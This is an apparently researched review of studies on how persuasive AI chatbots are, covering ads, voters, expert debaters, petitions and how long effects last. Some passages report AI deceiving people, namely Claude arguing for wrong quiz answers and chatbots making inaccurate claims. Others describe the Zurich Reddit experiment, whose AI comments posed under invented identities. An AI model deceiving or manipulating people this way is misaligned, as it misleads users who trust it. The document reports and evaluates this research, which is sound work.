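| Advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 (estimated from the 2025 study) |

All four models did better than the advertisement on tuition, by an average of 6.8 points, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on the minimum wage is less direct because a technical fault left people with a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from their earlier study. They reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the estimate from 9.7 to 5.9 points. The chatbots had a larger effect than either estimate.

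It is less clear that the chatbots had improved. On the tuition question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an effect of 20.3 points in March 2025, the same as the average of the four newer models. The chatbots' new lead on this measure came entirely from a drop in the advertisement's effect, from 19.1 to 13.5 points, even though it was the same 43-second video. On the full five-point scale, the chatbots' effect rose from 0.476 to 0.569 points, and the advertisement's fell by a similar amount, from 0.510 to 0.415.

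The advertisement may have done worse partly by chance, or because the August participants were different. For example, they were more favourable to in-state tuition before the experiment began. The chatbots also had new instructions and wrote more than twice as much as in March, with a median of 614 words per conversation instead of 281. Chen and colleagues attribute the stronger results to recent gains in general capability, but the experiments cannot separate the effect of those gains from the effects of these other changes. It is safer to conclude only that the newer chatbots beat this advertisement in this sample.

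The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no advertisement. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The standard errors of these averages are large, at 2.9 to 5.1 points, because results varied between issues and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and Claude's lead over Grok on that issue, 16.7 points to 10.7, is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude also led in the August experiment, though Grok was not quite last on every measure.

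All the models had larger effects when they argued for the two policies than when they argued against them. That may be because people who opposed the policies were easier to persuade. The researchers assigned each chatbot's side according to the participant's view, so they could not compare arguments for and against the policies on similar people.

The benchmark did not update the cost estimate because it included no new recruitment trial or follow-up survey to replace the 5-point effect in the original calculation. A stronger chatbot would lower the cost, but not enough to settle whether chatbots or advertisements cost less. On tuition, the newer models were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advertisement, which would cut the chatbot's relative cost by a third, whereas replacing the lowest expert answer with the median one cuts the cost of advertising by 93%.

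### Candidates in three national elections

Those experiments concerned policies. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could also change people's choice of candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

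The conversations shifted preferences by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, the shift was about 2 percentage points. The effect was larger among opponents. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the chatbot that supported her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

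In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, co-author David Rand called the US result "not a huge effect" but said it was substantially bigger than that of traditional video advertisements. Lin and colleagues were more cautious in their replies to the journal's reviewers, conceding that it was "not that much larger" than the effects of traditional advertising.

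The experiment did not test an advertisement, so these comparisons rely on other studies. The closest comparison is with Coppock and colleagues' 2016 figures, in which advertisements moved favourability by 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The chatbots were roughly two to three times as persuasive as those advertisements.

The ratio is rough because the scales differ. Coppock and colleagues asked about one candidate at a time, while Lin and colleagues asked people to place themselves between two, so answers could shift because people liked one candidate more or the other less. Two of the reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked whether this might have inflated the effect. Their later commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), compares the 2 to 3 points with an effect of less than 1 percentage point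 for political advertising. The advertising figure is for votes, so the 2-percentage-point shift in voting intentions is the better match.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. They describe the effects as two to three times as large as in the United States. Among people who had planned to vote for the other candidate, voting intentions shifted by roughly 10 percentage points. The largest effects, more than 10 points on a 0–100 scale, were in Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

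Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that more facts made little difference. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that human campaigning had much larger effects on ballot measures than on the choice of candidate in general elections. But the countries also differ in their party systems and levels of polarization, and the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

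The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested what made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers prohibited the chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effects fell significantly in both countries. Telling the Polish chatbot not to personalize its arguments made no significant difference, which is consistent with the small gains from personalization in other large experiments. The result on facts is harder to interpret, because the instructions also prohibited critical thinking and reasoned argument. One reviewer called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues similarly object in their 2026 benchmark that such a ban may make a model worse in general.

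In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The inaccuracies did not make them more persuasive. In the United States, the chatbot for Trump was less accurate than the one for Harris and, if anything, slightly less effective.

Lin and colleagues expect that campaigns will find it very hard to get voters to talk to their chatbots, particularly the other side's supporters, whose views shifted the most in these experiments. People who join survey panels and agree to take part in studies of AI may also be easier for a chatbot to persuade than other people. The effects were larger among participants who trusted AI more and smaller among those who were more involved in politics.

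Campaigns may also lose support simply by using AI, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report evidence that voters penalize campaigns for AI outreach. Chen and colleagues' cost estimate leaves out any such penalty, and the election experiments could not detect it because participants talked to the chatbots as part of a research study, not as campaign outreach.

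## AI compared with expert human persuaders

Before 2026, direct comparisons of AI with human persuaders gave conflicting results, and many of the humans were online workers with no special skill at persuasion. For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers, gave them time to prepare and offered them cash prizes. AI still moved opinions further than these experts did in text conversations. The paper appeared in June 2026, and the researchers revised it in November.

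### Paid persuaders in a quiz

The human opponents in the GPT-4 debate study earned nothing extra for being persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose a particular answer. That answer was right for about half of the questions and wrong for the others. The quiz had ten questions with two options each, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some worked alone.

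Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader promoted 59.9% of the time. Those figures exaggerate the influence of both, because quiz takers would have picked many of these answers anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones, while human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. By this measure, Claude had about one and a half times as much influence as human persuaders when it was truthful and nearly twice as much when it was deceptive.

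Claude started the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed it less often afterwards, but rejecting a human's false argument had no such effect. In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at deceiving them. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

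Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude benefited from confident wording. It used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than people did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. This difference became important in the later experiments with experts.

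### The unpublished Reddit experiment

The largest reported advantage for AI came from an experiment on unwitting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Posters award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider.

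The unpublished draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17% of the AI comments earned a delta, or 18% when the models had personal details inferred from the poster's history. The rate was 9% for a third version, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, and 3% for human comments.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, so the difference between 17% and 18% is a fair test of personalization, and it fits the small gains in other experiments. The comparison with people is much weaker. The human rate includes careless replies from anyone who commented, while a language model chose each AI comment from 16 drafts. The draft paper partly addresses this by comparing the AI with individual users, and it places the personalized version above 98% of the forum's most successful persuaders. But the researchers also excluded the 583 of 1,061 posts that were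 later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high.

The AI accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of invented testimony and skill at argument. The study analysed only the text, so its results do not show whether comments with false identities earned more deltas.

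Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to the experiment, although the researchers told the AI in one prompt that users had consented. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. Their short draft is the only account of the results.

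### An average of unlike studies

Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people in a meta-analysis of 12 estimates from seven studies, including the quiz and the GPT-4 debates, with 17,422 participants in total. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3.

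The estimates behind this average varied widely. About 76% of the variation between them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the narrow interval around the average is a poor guide to the result of any one comparison. Seven of the 12 estimates came from static messages, and five of the 12 came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two others came from Chen and colleagues' experiments with Claude, where the human side was a video or an advertisement.

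When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the AI model, the subject and the format together, AI did better compared with people in conversations than in static messages. They warn that this analysis may fit the data too closely, because it estimates six quantities from 12 results. Their search for studies also ended in May 2025, before the experiments with elite debaters.

*This House Debates AI* (2026), by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, reports on 100 debates, each judged by five raters, between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It scored higher than people on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. This is respectable for a model from 2024, but choosing the winner of a debate differs from changing one's own opinion.

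### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinion change directly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

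The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and told the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

The weakest human group was 132 randomly chosen Prolific workers, the best tenth of whom earned a £10 bonus. A second group came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade other people. The researchers invited roughly the top 10%, and 87 took part.

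The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions the experiments would use and were paid to research them. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50.

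The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each group of persuaders, in points on the 0–100 scale. The coached debaters are 43 elite debaters who returned for a second experiment.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
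| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Skill and preparation made people more persuasive. The elite debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so a study that tests AI only against crowd workers will exaggerate its lead over experts. But AI outperformed every human group, and it led on all ten issues. Its advantage was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the position.

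No individual clearly matched AI. Across the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. These individual estimates are less reliable than the group averages because each elite debater had only about 18 conversations. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates toward the group's average, which can hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than expected by chance. An unusually gifted person might still equal AI, but such people must be rare even among champions.

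The human persuaders were all strangers to the participants. A friend, a doctor or a local politician starts with some trust, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to them. Participants were also paid about £12 an hour to take part in conversations they might not have had otherwise.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. The 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

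The debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

It is unclear how much the coaching narrowed the gap. The June version of the paper gives AI's lead over the uncoached debaters as 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another that estimates AI's effect separately for each experiment. The reduction in the gap looks larger if the second figure is used.

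Slowing the AI and shortening its replies worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds per reply and written 54 words, while the AI had answered almost at once with 294 words. The researchers therefore made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 51 words on average. This version was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

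The slowed version is the fairer test of how well people and AI argue with the same time and space. In that test, AI was only as persuasive as extensively prepared champions. That is still a high standard, since the slowed AI had about twice the effect that random laypeople had in the first experiment.

A forecast of what AI could do for a campaign should use the result in which AI kept its advantages in speed and length. A campaign gets those advantages when it replaces people with AI, and no campaign would make its chatbot wait a minute and a half between short messages. Removing them in an experiment helps explain AI's lead but doesn't reduce it in practice.

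The unrestricted contest did not fully reflect real-world persuasion, because the software still limited the human persuaders. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more information than the debaters did, and might come closer to matching AI's persuasiveness.

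Speaking would also help human persuaders, since people can talk much faster than the debaters typed. These experiments tested only text, so they do not show that AI would beat the same debaters by phone or face to face.

### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive mainly because it gave more information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured this number on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counted the same. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

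Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

As in the earlier British chatbot experiments, the researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. They did randomize the speed and length limits, but those limits changed the number of words, the waiting time and the number of claims together, and also made the AI seem more human. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back more when they believed they were talking to a person, so seeming more human may account for part of the AI's lost advantage.

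The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters does not fit well with the claims explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12. Cutting AI's claims from 37 to 12 had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, the debaters should have been about 3.6 points behind the slowed AI, but they were level with it.

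Either people got more out of each claim, or the amount of text itself matters. A direct test would keep message length and timing the same and randomize the number of claims.

Accuracy varied widely between the AI models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group talked about something else.

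In the June version of the paper, Claude raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 17.2 percentage points, or about 17p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.4 points, which made AI nearly three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' own effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.0 to 12.8. AI's lead of 10.8 points was much clearer (6.4 to 15.1). More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more.

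The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier experiment on political action. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on six other techniques it had not been told to use, such as stirring emotion and helping people plan how to act.

This result makes it harder to argue that AI's lead is limited to survey answers. But the participants were giving away a small windfall, and the effect was no longer detectable when the researchers offered them another £1 months later. The canvassers normally raise money in person, so in the experiment they also couldn't use their voices or faces, or benefit from the awkwardness people feel about refusing someone in person.

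## Whether changed attitudes lead to action

Most of the experiments so far measured what people thought, but campaigns also want people to sign, donate or vote. Claude raised money for Save the Children, which showed that a chatbot can influence what people do. However, the methods that change attitudes most are not necessarily the best at getting people to act.

Attitude scores can overstate or understate how much a conversation affects what people do. Moving a slider from 40 to 55 takes no effort, and someone who does it may never give the cause any time or money. Someone who already rates the cause at 90 has little room to move up, but a conversation may still prompt them to donate for the first time, which an experiment that records only attitudes would miss.

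*Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljic, 2025) tested messages meant to convince people that they, their group or an advocacy organisation could make a difference. The messages often made people more willing to support a campaign, but changed their behaviour only in limited contexts.

Experiments with AI have also found gaps between changed attitudes and action. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against the conspiracy greatly improved these posts, while arguments for it had little effect on them.

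In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to static cards that also favoured one side. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In a test about investments, 35% of people who had preferred the other fund switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% to 65% after talking to Gemini. Of all participants, 17% asked to see a financial adviser about using their chosen strategy with their own money after reading the cards, compared with 19% to 20% after talking to Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 60% to 62% staked a small bonus on their strategy after talking to Gemini, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

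On policy issues, the study counted how many people agreed to sign a petition for the side that the cards or Gemini had argued for. The share was 34% after the cards and about 40% after Gemini. But the study only offered participants a petition that matched their final view, so Gemini could have gained signatures just by persuading more people, without making anyone more willing to act on their opinion.

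### The petition experiments

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign a particular petition. They ran two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults on Prolific. Each experiment used eight real petitions, six of which appeared in both. The ten petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform, pig farming, facial recognition and asylum seekers' right to work.

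Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group and instead discussed something nonpolitical, such as recycling. Everyone then rated their support again and had the chance to sign. Signing meant opening a separate page, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and clicking a button. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

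The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organisation over an alternative when allocating charity money | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own study bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) | not measured |
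| Clicks in a task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

No group read a leaflet or talked to a person about the petition, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect required a conversation with an AI. The researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that the AI conversations had effects comparable to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. They caution that the experiments they reviewed differ widely.

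The clicking task gave the least reliable result. Participants could click up to 100 times, and each click raised 3p for the organisation, so the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p. The effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

The effect on petition signing may have been larger in March partly because of new instructions designed to get people to act. But one set of instructions appeared in both experiments, and its effect also grew, from about 12 to 16.2 percentage points. Newer models or different petitions may therefore explain part of the increase.

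### Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on signing

The September experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions, making 15 conditions. The chatbot gave information about the petition, gave information about the organisation, or followed one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each condition's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. A condition's effect on support was a poor guide to its effect on signing, with a correlation of only 0.05 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the March experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

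These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals. Knowing which chatbot changed attitudes most did not help predict which one gained the most signatures, but people who support a petition are presumably still more likely to sign it than people who oppose it.

The experiments had too few conditions to rule out a moderate relationship between attitude change and action. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the September experiment, which had 15 conditions, and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the March experiment, which had eight. The September experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation was at least about 0.67, and the March experiment only if it was at least about 0.85. Pooling the two gives an interval from roughly −0.37 to 0.51, so a close relationship is unlikely, but a useful one is still possible.

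Chance variation in the signing rates also pulls the correlations toward zero. Each condition in September had about 430 people. If 30% of them signed, that rate would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The random prompts and the information about the petition differed by only about 1 point in their effects on signing, so there may have been little real variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

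The March experiment was better in this respect, with about 1,000 people per strategy. The strategies' effects on signing differed significantly, and the researchers' test implies that roughly two-thirds of the variation was real rather than due to chance.

In the March results, the strategies' effects on support for the petition also ranged from only 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and some were not statistically significant. Yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. This evidence does not depend on a correlation, and it indicates that a chatbot can get many more people to sign while hardly changing the group's average attitude.

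### Information and other strategies

The instruction to provide facts and evidence, which had worked best in the earlier British chatbot experiments, was again effective at changing attitudes. In September, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but the two had about the same effect on signing. In March, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points while the other seven averaged about 20. That 4-point gap has a standard error of at most about 1.7, so it is probably not due to chance.

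Presenting facts still gained many signatures, but fewer than the alternatives did. Across conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support for the petition (0.87 in September and 0.85 in March), but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

The other strategies in March came from research on how to get people to act:

- Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points.
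- Leading them from shared values through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points.
- Letting the chatbot choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.
- The remaining four strategies had effects between 16.2 and 20.6 points. They were to stir empathy and outrage, to describe people as the kind who act on their values, to have them imagine regretting inaction, and to explain what one person's action can achieve.

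The combined strategy's small lead over planning could be due to chance. Since all eight strategies worked fairly well, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign's main obstacle may be getting people to talk to the chatbot, rather than finding the right technique.

In the March experiment, the emotional strategy gained more signatures than the factual one, which complicates a common reading of the attitude studies. Bailey and Torres wrote that campaigns have traditionally used emotional appeals to get people to donate, sign or vote, and that conversational AI changes this because calm, evidence-based dialogue is the most persuasive. Their claim fits the attitude results well, but not the signature results from March.

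### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people favour, from mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already favour. Hackenburg and colleagues think the chatbots persuaded some participants and mobilized others. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had.

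This could explain why the two effects were unrelated. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale has changed their view considerably but still has little reason to sign. Someone who starts at 6 may need only a reminder that signing takes a minute. So the strategies that are best at winning over opponents may not be the ones that get supporters to sign.

Supporters also had less room to move up the scale, which could produce part of this pattern. The researchers checked and concluded that this did not explain the difference. However, the analysis was exploratory, and supporters may differ from other people in ways besides their opinion, such as how often they sign petitions.

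If this explanation is right, a safety test that measures only attitudes could miss a model's ability to mobilize people. In March, the chatbots raised average support for the petitions by 0.15 SD, which is less than 4 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. That is a smaller shift than the average of more than 9 points in the British chatbot experiments, yet the March conversations led almost 20 more people in every hundred to sign. Attitude scores could also overstate how useful a strategy that relies on facts is to a campaign seeking signatures.

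A model that scores a few points higher than another on a benchmark of persuasion on a policy question will not necessarily raise more money or gain more signatures. Larger differences may still carry over to action. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was better than professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising donations, though it used a different strategy for each.

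Outside a study, mobilizing people may also be easier than persuading them. Lin and colleagues expected campaigns to struggle to get the other side's supporters to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign that wants signatures can approach its own supporters, who are more likely to reply and, in these experiments, were more likely to act.

### Paid attention and easy acts

The petition experiments paid participants about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay in a conversation they might otherwise have ignored. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid invitation on Meta wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an effect of 19.7 percentage points would yield fewer than two extra signatures per thousand people reached. A campaign writing to its own supporters would probably do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

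Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026) is more cautious, writing in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into meaningful influence may be harder than the studies suggest. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence against mobilization than against persuasion, because a supporter's signature looks the same whether or not a chatbot prompted it.

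Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts. It has long been among the most popular apart from voting, and people can now do it as soon as an email arrives, as *How digital design shapes political participation* describes. A signature is still useful to an organisation, which in these experiments also gained permission to email the signer again. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test more demanding acts, such as getting vaccinated, and they acknowledge that the effects may not extend to them. The clicking task, the only one that required repeated effort, produced their weakest result.

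## How long the effects last

Chatbots' effects on policy opinions shrink considerably within about a month, while their effect on belief in conspiracy theories has lasted two months with no detectable loss. Researchers survey participants again to measure retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If a conversation moved opinion by 10 points and the treated group still differs from the control group by 4 points a month later, retention is 40%.

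### A lasting effect on conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it above the midpoint then talked with the model for about eight minutes. The model tried to refute their evidence or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated.

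In the first of two main studies, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The researchers surveyed participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation either time. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points in either direction, so the effect is unlikely to have faded much.

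The journal *Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article stated and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction of about 20% and its persistence for two months both remain. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The evidence for persistence still comes only from the first study, which has 748 people in the corrected data.

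### The follow-up measurements

Other follow-ups covered a range of subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included a side experiment in which a chatbot either presented social media favourably or weighed its pros and cons. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how warmly Democrats felt toward Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think about environmental policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) covered moral judgments. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) covered people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong.

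Effects in the table are in points on a 0–100 scale unless it gives another unit.

| Study and subject | Persuader | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy beliefs | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable change | About 100% | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues: policies on undocumented immigrants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 9.1 (0.363 on a five-point scale) | 5.2 (0.206) | 57% | 34% |
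| Same study | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 8.7 (0.349) | 4.9 (0.196) | 56% | 34% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: British policies | GPT-4o | 1 month | About 9 | About 3 to 4 | 36% and 42% | – |
| *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*: US presidential candidates | Several models | Over a month | 2 to 3 | About 1 | About a third | – |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: British policies | Six AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% | 31% |
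| Same study | Humans | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 31% |
| Same study: share of a £1 bonus donated | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | 21.3 percentage points | Not detectable | – | – |
| Velez and colleagues: social media | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% | 14% |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*: warmth toward Republicans | AI chatbot | 1 week | – | About 0.15 SD | Less than half | 16% |
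| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*: moral judgments | AI chatbot | 2 weeks | 0.107 on an index of change | 0.128 | About 120% | Up to 12% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*: intellectual humility | AI chatbot | 2 weeks | 0.41 SD | 0.41 SD | About 100% | Up to 14% |

Many of these retention figures are rough because each is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. Chen and colleagues' 57% could plausibly be anything from about 40% to 75%. The 60% for social media attitudes is compatible with the effect mostly fading or not fading at all.

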